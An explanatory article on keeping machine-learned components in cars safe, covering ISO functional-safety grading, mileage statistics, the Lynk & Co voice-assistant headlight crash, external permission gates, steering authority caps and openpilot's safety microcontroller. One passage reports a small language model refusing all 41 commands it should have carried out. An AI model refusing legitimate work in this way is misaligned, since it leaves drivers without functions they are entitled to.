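# Containing AI in Cars: Non-Critical Tasks, Limited Authority and Runtime Safety Wrappers

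## Safety-critical functions and why learned components are hard to assure

Modern cars carry machine-learned software, which engineers train on examples instead of writing rule by rule. It finds lane markings in camera images, recognises pedestrians, predicts where other vehicles will go and, in some designs, chooses the steering and braking commands. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, notes that it can outperform hand-written software at such jobs. But nobody can fully specify its behaviour or prove in advance that it will be safe. Containing AI in cars means designing the vehicle so that people stay safe even when the learned component gets something wrong.

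How much containment a component needs depends on its job and on how much of the driving a human still does. Steering and braking are safety-critical functions, meaning their failure or wrong action can injure someone, whereas a model that suggests music can fail often without hurting anyone. The engineering body SAE International has a scale for how much of the driving is automated. At Levels 1 and 2, the car helps with speed, steering or both while the driver keeps watching the road. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver may have to take over. At Level 4, it needs no driver within its conditions, and at Level 5, it can drive wherever a person could.

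### Grading a function under ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, covers harm from malfunctioning electronics and software. Engineers start with a hazard, such as the car drifting out of its lane, and list the driving situations in which it could happen. They then rate each situation on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries, or injuries a person may not survive). Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how often a car is in that situation, whether or not anything fails. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how easily the people involved could still avoid the harm, which is difficult or impossible at C3.

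A lookup table turns the marks into a class. Functions that need no special safety measures get QM, for "quality managed". The rest get an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D, and D requires the most rigorous development. If no mark is zero, the class depends on the sum of the three digits: 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. The hazard as a whole gets the strictest class given to any of its situations.

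*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), written for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, analyses one such function. Lane centring keeps a car in its lane, usually by requesting torque from the power steering. If it steers too little on a divided highway at 100 to 130 km/h while the driver, trusting the system, is looking elsewhere, the car could leave the road and hit something rigid, so severity is S3. Exposure is E4 because cars spend more than a tenth of their operating time in this kind of driving, and controllability is C3 because an inattentive driver is unlikely to recover in time. The digits add up to 10, which gives ASIL D. For an attentive driver, the assessment rates the same hazard ASIL B. With severity and exposure unchanged, that corresponds to C1, "simply controllable".

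Two grades therefore depend on an assumption about human attention, which NHTSA's analysts had reason to doubt. They cite one study in which disengaged drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer in response to a warning, and others in which drivers took about 10 seconds to return their attention to the road. At 120 km/h a car covers 23 metres in the shorter time and 333 metres in the longer. For Levels 4 and 5, where the car may not have a steering wheel, the analysts found no clear guidance on controllability in ISO 26262 and assumed C3 throughout. One hazard, lane centring that steers too hard, stayed at D even with an attentive driver at Level 1, because the analysts assumed that nothing caps its torque.

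A situation can be classed as QM even though someone could die in it. For example, the marks S3, E1 and C1 add up to 5, which gives QM, because the situation is very rare and drivers can easily control it. A designer who wants to give an AI component only tasks that cannot hurt anyone therefore has to look at the severity mark as well as the final class.

The ASIL determines how developers must work. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, counted 83 software methods in the standard, from coding guidelines to measures of test coverage, which it recommends more or less strongly depending on the ASIL. As they reconstruct it, the underlying principle is that sufficiently rigorous development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Developers write complete safety requirements, refine them step by step into code, and check each step against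 the one before. The standard focuses on this process rather than on measuring how often the finished software errs.

### Harm without a fault

A system can mistake a line of road repair for a lane marking even when the lane camera and processor work and the program runs exactly as its developers built it. Because nothing has malfunctioned in such a case, NHTSA left perception failures and poor lighting out of its study and called for a separate analysis.

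ISO 21448, the standard for the "safety of the intended functionality", covers harm that arises when a system operates as intended but meets a situation beyond its abilities, or when people misuse it in ways its makers could have foreseen. For learned perception, this is the more important of the two standards, because a network that misreads a scene has usually suffered no fault.

A third document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 for their insufficient performance. It adds a model of how AI errors arise, a safety life cycle, guidance on managing data, and a way of building a safety argument for each project. It deliberately omits detailed requirements because ISO considers the uses of AI too varied, and the technology too quick to change, to specify them. It therefore gives carmakers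 a method for arguing that their AI is safe enough, but no threshold for deciding whether it is. ISO already lists the document for revision.

### A specification made of examples

Salay and Czarnecki trace the difficulty of assuring learned components to specification, using pedestrian recognition as an example. Rules define a human category like "pedestrian" only in part, and people need examples to fill in the rest. Developers turn to machine learning for this reason, but they then give up the complete written requirement from which ISO 26262 starts.

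For a learned component, the training data serve as the specification. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that such a specification will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect data for every combination of camera image and laser scan. Between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two training examples should get a response between their labels. A written rule such as "never request more than 3 newton-metres of steering torque" covers an unlimited number of untested cases, whereas a training set offers no such guarantee beyond its own examples, and even those may not be representative.

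Salay and Czarnecki estimated what share of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 remain usable for learned components, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods become unusable, even if engineers can read the model's inner workings. If there is a specification but engineers cannot read the model, about three quarters of the verification methods become unusable, but almost all of the testing methods still work. A neural network that detects pedestrians has neither a specification nor inner workings that engineers can read.

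Better proof tools would not close this gap on their own, because a proof needs a statement to prove. The committee notes that formal methods can certify a network against certain narrowly defined image disturbances, such as small changes in pixel values, but that in 2025 these methods did not scale to large networks. Ullrich and colleagues likewise saw no prospect of formal safety proofs for complex driving systems when they wrote their survey.

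### Errors and novelty

That leaves testing, which shows that learned components keep making errors. Some errors come from the scene, such as distant objects, darkness, fog or a child hidden behind a parked van. Others come from the way networks learn. Training favours common cases over rare ones, and on the road the rare ones are often the dangerous ones. Human annotators miss objects or draw boxes in the wrong place. Networks also pick up accidental patterns, as when a classifier told bears from dogs by the snow in the background. The National Academies committee expects that learned perception will never be perfect and wants system designers to plan for that. It concludes that learned components do not yet meet the standards for safety-critical use, because their statistical foundations give too little weight to rare events and nobody can guarantee that they will perform equally well in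 every condition they are meant for.

Roads are also an "open world", in the committee's term, where new kinds of vehicles and objects appear even within the conditions designers planned for. Error rates rise when the mix of situations departs from the mix in the training data, a problem known as distribution shift. The natural remedy is a novelty detector, a component that raises an alarm at unfamiliar input, but it can also fail on unfamiliar input. A network learns to represent only the features its training task required, so an object that is new in some other respect may register as familiar. The detector is also hard to evaluate, because engineers who collect novel examples will usually want to train on them, after which the examples are no longer novel. Engineers must also assume that the novel examples in the test resemble those the car will meet later, which nobody can check before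 release. The same problems affect detecting that the car has left the conditions it was designed for.

The committee's answer is an "outer loop" that detects new things, collects data on them, retrains the network and releases it again. This is sensible, but it makes assurance harder. Ullrich and colleagues point out that further training changes the network's weights, and with them its behaviour, so earlier proofs and validations no longer hold. An open world requires frequent retraining, and the safety case has to be revisited each time.

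### What mileage can show

One might hope to bypass all this by driving the car until its record speaks for itself. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, calculated how far that would be. If a car has a failure rate F per mile, the chance that it completes n miles without failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is no higher than F, testers need

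n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

miles without a single failure. American traffic in 2013 killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so F is 0.0000000109. For 95 percent confidence the numerator is ln(0.05), or about −3.0, and the result is 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years.

The 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes no deaths and would show only that the car is no worse than the average of human traffic. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles by the same method. Showing a rate ten times lower than the human one takes 2.75 billion miles without a death, since lower rates need longer tests. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a fatality rate near the human level to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, during which testers would observe about 96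 deaths. *Automated Driving System Safety (2020)* criticises billion-mile estimates from RAND, the supplier Mobileye and Volvo for using the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection is fair for small counts, but it does not apply to the 275 million miles, which come from the binomial distribution, and it matters little at 96 deaths.

Fleets have grown far beyond what test programmes could manage in 2016. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had reached 271 million driverless miles by September 2026, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026). Even if nobody had died over that distance, the formula would show only that the fatality rate was below about 1.11 per 100 million miles, which is roughly the human average of 2013. Waymo also covered this distance in commercial service, whereas a safety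 case has to be ready before release.

The mileage is large enough to estimate the rates of more common kinds of crash. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes Waymo's own comparison with human drivers, which shows 841 fewer injury crashes. An 82% reduction of that size implies about 185 crashes instead of an expected 1,026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study covering about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for humans. That rate implies about 64 Waymo crashes, enough to estimate it to within roughly 25%. These results are strong for the cars and roads studied, but they apply less well to the next software version, other cities, or the rarest and worst events.

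### Four ways to contain a learned component

The National Academies committee wants learned components that maintain a verified level of accuracy throughout their operating conditions. Until such components exist, engineers can accept a certain error rate and handle the errors elsewhere in the design, an option the committee mentions in passing when it discusses accuracy targets.

Car designers have four ways to make safety depend on something other than the AI being right. They can keep AI to tasks that are not safety-critical. They can set an authority limit, a fixed cap on what the component may command, such as a maximum steering torque. They can restrict the roads, speeds and weather in which the system operates, known as its operational design domain (ODD). Or they can let a capable learned component, the main controller, do the driving and build a runtime safety wrapper around it.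 The wrapper consists of a monitor that checks whether the main controller's behaviour is still acceptable and a fallback that acts when it is not, for example by braking in lane. ISO 26262 allows engineers, under certain conditions, to split an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) between two components. Designers often combine these methods.

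## Keeping AI to tasks that are not safety-critical

The most cautious of these strategies gives the AI only tasks in which no failure can hurt anyone. To test a task, engineers consider every output the component could produce, including nonsense, a late answer and no answer, in every situation the car could be in. If no combination can injure someone, the task is not safety-critical. A program that picks the next song passes this test. If it can also set the volume, the answer is less clear, because a sudden loud noise at a busy junction could startle the driver.

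In the terms of ISO 26262, the test asks for severity S0 in every situation, which is stricter than a QM rating.

Once a task is judged not safety-critical, the safety argument depends on the rest of the car, not on the AI's accuracy. The hazard analysis must be correct. The AI's output must have no path to an actuator that can injure someone, either through other software or through a person who acts on it. The AI's software must also not interfere with safety-critical software running alongside it. ISO 26262 calls this requirement freedom from interference.

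### Freedom from interference

Haworth (2017), in *A question about ISO26262*, quotes the standard's definition of freedom from interference as an "absence of cascading failures between two or more elements" that could violate a safety requirement. A failure cascades when it makes another part of the system fail. TASKING's white paper on automotive software, *Freedom From Memory Interference* (2021), lists the three types of interference in the standard: memory, timing and execution, and the exchange of information.

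If a voice assistant shares a computer with emergency braking, it could overwrite data that the braking software needs, use so much processor time that braking commands come late, or corrupt the messages that the braking software receives. Even a delay of a tenth of a second matters, because a car at 120 km/h travels another 3.3 metres in that time.

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes the usual protections. A memory protection unit stops software in one partition from reading or writing the memory of another. A watchdog checks that tasks run in the right order and for the right time. End-to-end protection secures messages between control units against any software they pass through. Without such measures, all the software on a control unit has to meet the highest ASIL that any of it requires. A chat assistant on the same unit as an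 ASIL D steering function would then have to be developed to ASIL D, and nobody knows how to do that for a language model.

Separate computers used to provide much of this isolation, but carmakers are now merging them. Telematics Wire (2026) describes Zenith, a platform from the supplier ECARX that runs the infotainment system and driver assistance on a single chip. Software partitions on such a chip still share caches, memory and internal connections. A busy program in one partition can therefore slow down another, as *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (2026) explains. Hardware that copies data without involving the processor can also bypass access controls placed at the processor, according to *System-Level Isolation for Mixed-Criticality RISC-V SoCs* (2026).

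Engineers can address these problems without understanding the AI. For instance, *Towards Timing Isolation for Mixed-Criticality Communication in Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025) presents a design that sends urgent network data straight into the critical application's memory, bypassing the normal Linux network software. Delays stayed predictable even under heavy traffic from other programs.

### The Lynk & Co crash

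On the evening of 25 February 2026, someone in a Z20, an electric SUV from the Chinese carmaker Lynk & Co, asked the voice assistant to turn off the reading lights while the car was travelling on an unlit highway. Most reports attribute the request to the driver, though Gasgoo's *When Voice Can Turn Off Headlights, Who Controls Safety?* (2026) attributes it to a passenger. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), the system took this as a request to turn off all the car's lights, and the headlights went out. The driver asked the assistant to turn them back on. According to InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed*, the assistant replied that the "operation could not be completed", and the car hit a barrier. Internet Info Agency reported no injuries.

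The next day Mu Jun, a Lynk & Co executive, apologised and announced an over-the-air software update. Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026) quotes Mu as saying that from then on "headlights can only be turned off manually while the vehicle is in motion."

Owners of other cars tried the same thing. Internet Info Agency's comparison of brands found that Zeekr models and the Deepal S05 switched off their headlights while driving when told to "turn off all lights", although Zeekr's customer service said that its cars normally allow this only in Park. Tesla and Xiaomi cars required the driver to park first. Ismail (2026) reports in *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* that cars mostly blocked commands that named the headlights, but some models accepted vaguer commands about all the lights. This suggests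 that some carmakers tied their safeguard to the wording of the command instead of to the headlights.

The Z20 did not meet the requirement that the AI's output have no path to a safety-critical function. Memory, timing and communication may all have worked perfectly, and the lighting system carried out a valid command. A voice assistant is harmless when it controls only reading lights, but this one could also control the headlights. In a rough rating, losing the headlights at speed on a dark road could kill (S3), cars are fairly often on such roads (E3), and most drivers might manage to stop safely (C2). The digits add up to 8, which gives ASIL B.

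A permission check outside the language component would have prevented the assistant from turning off the headlights. It would sit between the assistant and the headlights and receive only the requested action and the car's own readings of speed and gear, not the spoken words. It could apply one short rule: a voice command may turn the headlights on at any time but off only in Park. The assistant would still have misunderstood the request on 25 February, but the check would have let it turn off only the reading lights. The check would also have stopped any other misunderstood command from turning off the headlights outside Park. Gasgoo describes a similar "safety gate" and reports that owners of other models of the same brand found the command blocked while in Drive.

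The driver also needed a way to undo the error. Owners told Gasgoo that holding the high-beam lever would force the lights back on, but a driver in sudden darkness has little time to discover that. City News Service's *China to Ban Futuristic Car Controls That Endanger Safety* (2026) reports that Chinese standards due in 2027 would stop voice commands from automatically disabling headlights, braking or steering in a moving car, or require a second confirmation and a physical action such as pressing a button. Internet Info Agency's *MIIT Proposes Mandatory Physical Buttons for 19 Driving Functions, Effective July 2027* (2026) describes a separate draft that would require dedicated physical controls for functions such as wipers, turn signals and gear selection.

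### Why the language model cannot be its own gate

A better language model would make fewer such mistakes, so carmakers may be tempted to let it decide which commands are safe. *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models make that decision in 202 written scenarios. Each scenario included a command, details of the speaker, the state of the vehicle and the available functions. The models chose among seven responses, such as executing the command, refusing it, asking for confirmation or leaving it to the driver's own controls. For example, a model should execute a driver's request to set the temperature in a parked car, but leave a request to turn off lane assist at highway speed to the driver's own controls.

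The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, matched the reference answer 89.1% of the time. The three strongest models each executed two or three of the 161 commands that they should not have executed immediately. A much smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, made no such error when given only general safety guidance, but it also refused all 41 commands that it should have carried out.

Stronger models may well get all 161 right, but by the formula for failure-free miles, a perfect score would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate on commands like these is below about 1.8 percent. Afroze and colleagues also warn that their scenarios do not reflect how often drivers give each kind of command. They conclude that the model's commands should pass independent checks of permissions and vehicle state before the car carries them out.

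Ambiguous requests are harder still. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests AI assistants in a simulated car with 58 software tools and 19 rules to follow. When requests were ambiguous, GPT-5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 68% of tasks, but succeeded in all three on only 36%. The main cause was that the model acted before it had the information it needed.

Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, put ordinary code around a language model and entered the combination in a CAR-bench competition. One rule says that when the air conditioning goes on, any window open more than 20% must close. If the windows are 25, 100, 0 and 10 percent open and the model proposes only to switch on the air conditioning, the code finds that the first two windows must also close and sends the proposal back. The combination solved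 16 of 30 hidden tasks in all three attempts, against 15 for the organisers' baseline, but took 19 seconds per turn instead of 3. The code could verify that the driver had said yes to a question, but not whether the assistant should have asked one.

The system is designed to complete tasks, and a safety gate would need different design choices. A language model translates the written policy into rules, and it can mistranslate or omit one. If a check crashes, the system ignores it and carries on. A gate for headlights should use rules that engineers have written and reviewed, and the headlights should stay on if the gate crashes.

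### Hazards from QM-classified AI

Permission checks protect only the functions that someone has recognised as dangerous. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) that engineers often overlook learned perception because they take a QM rating to mean that a component needs no further safety analysis.

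One example is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways. Learned perception helps decide whether the car is on a suitable road. If the software misidentifies a similar road nearby as the motorway, the system could offer hands-free driving there. If the driver accepts, the car could then compute a wrong path, leave its lane and hit another vehicle.

Abbaspour and colleagues rate the unintended activation under ISO 26262 as S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. The digits add up to 6, which gives QM, so the standard requires no special measures. They also note in their table that the driver is responsible for activating the system only where it is safe. They then rate the same event under ISO 21448, which covers harm that occurs without a fault. The severity and controllability ratings are unchanged, but ISO 21448 requires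 a further assessment of the remaining risk whenever both are above zero.

Like the class for lane centring, the QM rating depends on an assumption about the driver. Abbaspour and colleagues point out that drivers may not know which conditions the system needs. If they cannot tell that the offer is wrong, and notice the bad steering too late, C3 would be a fairer controllability score, which would raise the total to 7 and the class to ASIL A.

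To reduce the risk, they propose combining GPS, cameras and radar, and setting measurable requirements for the classifier, including no more than one false classification in ten hours. They also give a sample target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, ten hours cover 1,000 kilometres, so the classifier could make a thousand errors in a million kilometres. To meet the target, the driver and the rest of the system would have to catch all but one of them.

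The example is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence of how common such hazards are. But S2 stands for severe injuries, so the function would fail the strict test regardless of its exposure and controllability.

### Assistants, directions and advice

An assistant that can only talk cannot apply the brakes, but it can distract the driver who does. Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*, studied drivers on public roads while they talked to Google's Gemini Live. Every few seconds a device on the collarbone vibrated, and the driver had to press a button. Drivers missed 29% of the signals when they were only following directions on the screen, 43 to 45% when talking to Gemini, and 43% on a hands-free phone call. Their average glance at the screen stayed well below two seconds, the limit in NHTSA's guidelines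 for visual displays, but NHTSA has no guidelines for voice interfaces.

Monk and colleagues regard this as support for safe deployment, because large studies of everyday driving have not linked hands-free calls to more crashes. Two of the five authors work for Google, and the route avoided highways, so the result needs repeating elsewhere. *ChatGPT on the Road* (2025), a driving-simulator study, found signs that a conversational assistant could even improve driving. Applied strictly, though, the test for a harmless task excludes almost anything that talks to a driver, since a badly timed sentence could contribute to a crash. A more usable standard would require the assistant to add no more risk than a hands-free call, but that is a claim about acceptable risk and needs its own evidence.

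Navigation suggestions also work through the driver. If the software picks a slow route, the driver may lose ten minutes. If it directs the driver the wrong way into a one-way street, safety depends on the driver seeing the sign, and an instruction given 30 metres before the junction leaves about two seconds at 50 km/h. Directions are nearly harmless when the driver has time to check them against the road and can ignore them without consequence. The hands-free offer doesn't meet this condition because the driver may not know where the system works. A navigation component can also become safety-critical without any change to its code. If a later software version uses its position estimate to decide whether hands-free driving is available, an error that previously caused only a delay could put the car in the wrong lane. Engineers therefore have to repeat the hazard analysis whenever another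 component starts using the AI's output.

The hardest case is a language model that advises the driving system, as a vision-language model does in Waymo's cars. Suppose the model warns of flooded roads. A false warning might make the car brake sharply in front of a lorry, and a missed flood might let it drive into the water. The model is harmless only if the driving system stays safe after either error, for instance because the model can only choose among manoeuvres that the system has already found safe without its help. The model may still prevent some crashes, but engineers cannot count on that in the safety case. If they rely on its warnings to reach an acceptable level of safety, a missed warning can injure someone, and the model has become safety-critical.

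### The argument for the strategy and its cost

The case for keeping AI to harmless tasks runs as follows:

1. Nobody can yet show in advance that a learned component will err rarely enough for safety-critical work.
2. If none of a component's possible outputs can injure anyone, its error rate does not matter for safety.
3. Engineers can identify tasks for which this is true.
4. Engineers can confine the component to those tasks.
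5. So engineers can use AI for those tasks without first proving how well it performs.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 to 4 alone, and premise 1 explains why anyone would want it. Error rates do not matter where errors cannot hurt anyone, almost by definition. Confining the component is ordinary engineering. It is harder on shared chips, but it can be tested, and Lynk & Co shipped its restriction within a day of the crash. Most of the doubt is about identifying which tasks are not safety-critical. Someone has to foresee that a request about reading lights could affect the headlights, or that a driver will accept an offer on the wrong road. The strategy replaces trust in the AI with trust in the people who analyse the hazards. This is a gain because others can review a hazard analysis line by line, which they cannot do with a neural network.

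The strategy rules out the uses in which AI could save lives. Abbaspour and colleagues name emergency braking and lane keeping among the functions that depend on learned perception. Neither can pass the test. An emergency brake that misses a pedestrian may allow a death, and one that reacts to a shadow may cause a rear-end collision. The strategy also excludes driverless cars altogether. Waymo's own comparison of its cars with human drivers works out to about three fewer injury crashes per million miles. A carmaker that followed the strategy everywhere would give up that benefit.

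A defender of this restriction could reply that this record exists only because Waymo put its cars on the road before anyone had such evidence, and that a rule for new technology has to work with what people know at the time. That is a fair reason to demand other safeguards before release, but it does not justify leaving learned perception out of emergency braking, because people also die when cars lack it. For such functions, carmakers have to accept that the AI can cause harm and look for ways to limit that harm, such as capping how hard the AI may brake or steer.

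## Limiting what the AI may command

Engineers enforce an authority limit with a small piece of ordinary software between the AI and the steering, brakes or motor, which passes on only commands inside a fixed cap. If the AI requests a steering torque u and the cap is U, the steering receives

max(−U, min(U, u)),

which lies between −U and U for every number u. Nobody has to know how the network arrived at u or how often it errs. Engineers verify the few lines of code that apply the cap, and for those lines they can write the complete specification that a neural network lacks.

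The guarantee holds only if the AI has no other route to the steering, the steering hardware follows the commands it receives, and no other program can change U. The code must also handle outputs that are not ordinary numbers. In the programming language C, every greater-than or less-than comparison with "not a number" is false, so a carelessly written cap can let that value through. The code also needs a rule for late or missing outputs, such as fading the torque to zero.

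Capping the network's commands lets engineers base the safety argument on the cap instead of the network. For example, NHTSA's analysts rated excessive steering by a lane-centring system ASIL D, assuming uncapped torque. A designer can develop the torque-capping software to ASIL D and not rely on the network to prevent that hazard.

### Kinds of limit

The most obvious limit is a cap on the size of each command, and for steering the right cap depends on speed. A car with wheelbase L, travelling at speed v with its front wheels turned by an angle δ (in radians), accelerates sideways at approximately v²δ/L. With a wheelbase of 2.9 metres and a cap of one degree, the car can reach 0.6 m/s² at 36 km/h, which passengers barely notice. At 108 km/h, the same angle would produce 5.4 m/s², more than enough to take the car out of its lane. Holding sideways acceleration to 3 m/s² requires a cap of 5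 degrees at the lower speed and about half a degree at the higher one.

The safety argument then also depends on the speed reading. Many power steering units allow high torque for parking, on the assumption that the car is barely moving. Anyone who sends such a unit a falsely low speed on a motorway makes it allow parking torque, which the driver may not be strong enough to resist.

Limiting how fast a command can change stops the AI from jumping straight to the largest permitted command. For sideways motion, the usual measure is lateral jerk, the rate at which lateral acceleration changes. With jerk capped at 5 m/s³, a car needs at least 0.6 seconds to build up to a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s², and a driver can feel the steering move during that time.

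Weak commands can also do harm if they last. A steady sideways acceleration of 0.1 m/s² moves a car 0.9 metres in 4.2 seconds. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which administers the main international vehicle rules, therefore limits how long some manoeuvres may take and how far they may go. Its *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) requires a car to complete an assisted lane change in under 5 seconds. In emergency steering, where the car swerves by itself to avoid a collision, each swerve may shift the car no more than 0.75 metres towards a side with no lane marking.

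The speeds at which a car may perform a manoeuvre can depend on how far its sensors reach. Under the 2018 rules, a car may generally start an assisted lane change only if a vehicle approaching from behind at 130 km/h, just beyond sensor range, could slow down in time. The calculation assumes that the approaching driver starts braking at 3 m/s² after 0.4 seconds and must end up at least one second behind. With the minimum permitted rear sensor range of 55 metres, the lowest speed for a lane change is about 85 km/h. With a range of 100 metres, it is about 53 km/h. A maximum speed alone would therefore not prevent lane changes at speeds too low to be safe.

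The last kind of limit gives the driver priority by ensuring that they can override the system in the time the other caps allow. Regulation 79 caps the force needed to override assisted steering at 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag. On a steering wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, that is about 9.5 newton-metres of torque.

### The limits in openpilot

openpilot is an open-source driver assistance system that owners can add to an existing car. Its developer, comma.ai, publishes the safety code along with the rest. A neural network helps plan the path, and the system then steers and controls speed at Level 2, so the driver has to watch the road throughout.

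comma.ai's documentation page, *Safety*, sets out two main requirements. The driver must always be able to take back control immediately by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path so quickly that the driver cannot react safely. The company bases its limits on ISO 11270 and ISO 15622, the standards for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control. At the steering limit, the car would take 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways, which implies a sideways acceleration of about 2.5 m/s² if the acceleration is constant.

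A separate microcontroller board called the panda enforces these requirements. It sits between the computer running the neural network and the car's internal network. According to comma.ai's blog post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, the board keeps a variable that determines whether control messages may reach the car. Turning on cruise control allows the messages through, and cancelling cruise control or pressing the brake blocks them. The board also restricts the messages themselves. They go through the manufacturer's driver-assistance interface, so the car's own steering unit applies its limits as well.

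The panda's code is small enough to test in ways that the neural network is not. According to *opendbc*, the project that contains the safety code, the board starts in a silent mode and cannot send anything until other software selects a safety mode. Automated tests cover every supported car variant and must execute every line of the safety logic. The developers also check the code against MISRA C, a set of rules for safer C programming, and plant errors to see whether that check catches them. Full line coverage does not prove the code correct, since a line can run in a test and still be wrong for some input. But it is a more meaningful standard here than it would be for a neural network, which runs in full on every image.

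In May 2025 comma.ai added support for Tesla cars and changed how it caps their steering. *openpilot 0.9.9*, the release announcement, describes caps on lateral acceleration and jerk that are the same at every speed. The company planned to extend them to other cars that it steers by angle. The change ties the steering limit to the car's motion, as recommended in the wheelbase example.

The blog post concludes that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network, and comma.ai invites users to modify the network freely as long as they leave the panda code and the driver monitoring alone. This conclusion holds for the two requirements that the company chose, and only if an attentive driver handles everything else.

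### UN limits on assisted steering

The UN rules for Level 2 systems use similar figures. The original version of UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) lets a manufacturer specify the maximum lateral acceleration at which a car must hold its lane, up to 3 m/s² for passenger cars. It also caps lateral jerk, averaged over half a second, at 5 m/s³. openpilot's 0.9 seconds per metre is consistent with limits of about this size.

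A car may exceed 3 m/s² in a corner if it shows the driver what is coming, has no inattention warning active, stays controllable and keeps to the speed limit it has determined. For lane changes, the rule requires a system designed to add no more than 1.5 m/s² to the acceleration from the curve itself and to stay within 3.5 m/s² in total. The 2018 version of Regulation 79 allowed an addition of only 1 m/s².

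Manufacturers have reasons to want a higher limit. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020), a record on a site that tracks vehicle regulations, describes a proposal to allow lateral acceleration of 4 m/s² up to 60 km/h, falling steadily to 3 m/s² at 80 km/h, except in heavy rain or cold weather. At 60 km/h, the higher limit would let a car follow a curve with a radius of 69 metres instead of 93, but it would also let the system steer that hard by mistake on a straight road.

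### Whether the driver has time

Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide, so that it has 0.9 metres on each side. The road is straight, and the AI suddenly steers towards the edge with constant lateral acceleration a. The car starts to leave its lane after

t = √(2 × 0.9 / a)

seconds. Forward speed does not appear in the formula, although it matters greatly for what happens next.

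The driver has less time than this, because a car that is already moving sideways keeps going after the correction begins. If the driver reacts after t seconds and pushes the car back with acceleration b, the car first travels ½at² and then another (at)²/2b before its sideways motion stops. To keep the total within 0.9 metres, the correction has to begin by

t = √(2 × 0.9 / (a(1 + a/b))).

The table assumes a firm correction of 3 m/s² that takes effect immediately. Its last column gives the sharpest curve the system could follow at 120 km/h with the same cap.

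| Cap on lateral acceleration | Car reaches lane edge | Correction must begin by | Smallest curve radius at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s² | 1.9 s | 1.8 s | 2,200 m |
| 1 m/s² | 1.3 s | 1.2 s | 1,100 m |
| 3 m/s² | 0.8 s | 0.5 s | 370 m |

A disengaged driver who steers 0.7 seconds after a warning, as in the study NHTSA's analysts cited, has time to spare with a cap of 0.5 or 1 m/s². With a cap of 3 m/s², the driver starts to steer just before the car reaches the edge, but the car still ends up more than half a metre over the line.

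The jerk limit gives the driver just enough time in this case. If lateral acceleration builds up at 5 m/s³ before levelling off at 3 m/s², the car reaches the edge after 1.1 seconds, and the driver has 0.8 seconds to begin correcting instead of 0.5. A driver who reacts after 0.7 seconds then stays in the lane. The calculation is optimistic because the driver also needs time to build up a correction, and because it assumes a reaction to a warning, whereas a faulty steering command may come without one.

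Even modest caps are inadequate if drivers react more slowly. UNECE's lane-change rule assumes that a driver approaching from behind starts braking 1.4 seconds after the manoeuvre begins, unless at least a second of sideways movement was visible beforehand. A driver who took 1.4 seconds to respond to a steering fault would be too late with a cap of 1 m/s², and no cap in the table allows for the 10 seconds that drivers may need to return their attention to the road.

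Regulation 171 requires monitoring to keep drivers from drifting that far, but above 10 km/h the car may wait until the driver has looked away for 5 seconds before it gives the first warning. In 5 seconds, a car accelerating sideways at 0.5 m/s² moves more than 6 metres. To protect the driver for that long, sideways acceleration would have to be capped at about 0.07 m/s². At 120 km/h, a system with that cap could follow only curves with a radius of 15 kilometres or more, so no single cap can both protect an inattentive driver on a straight road and let the system steer through ordinary bends.

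Designers could allow high acceleration only when the road curves, but a state-dependent rule like this needs trustworthy information about the road. A fixed cap is appealing mainly because it works without that information.

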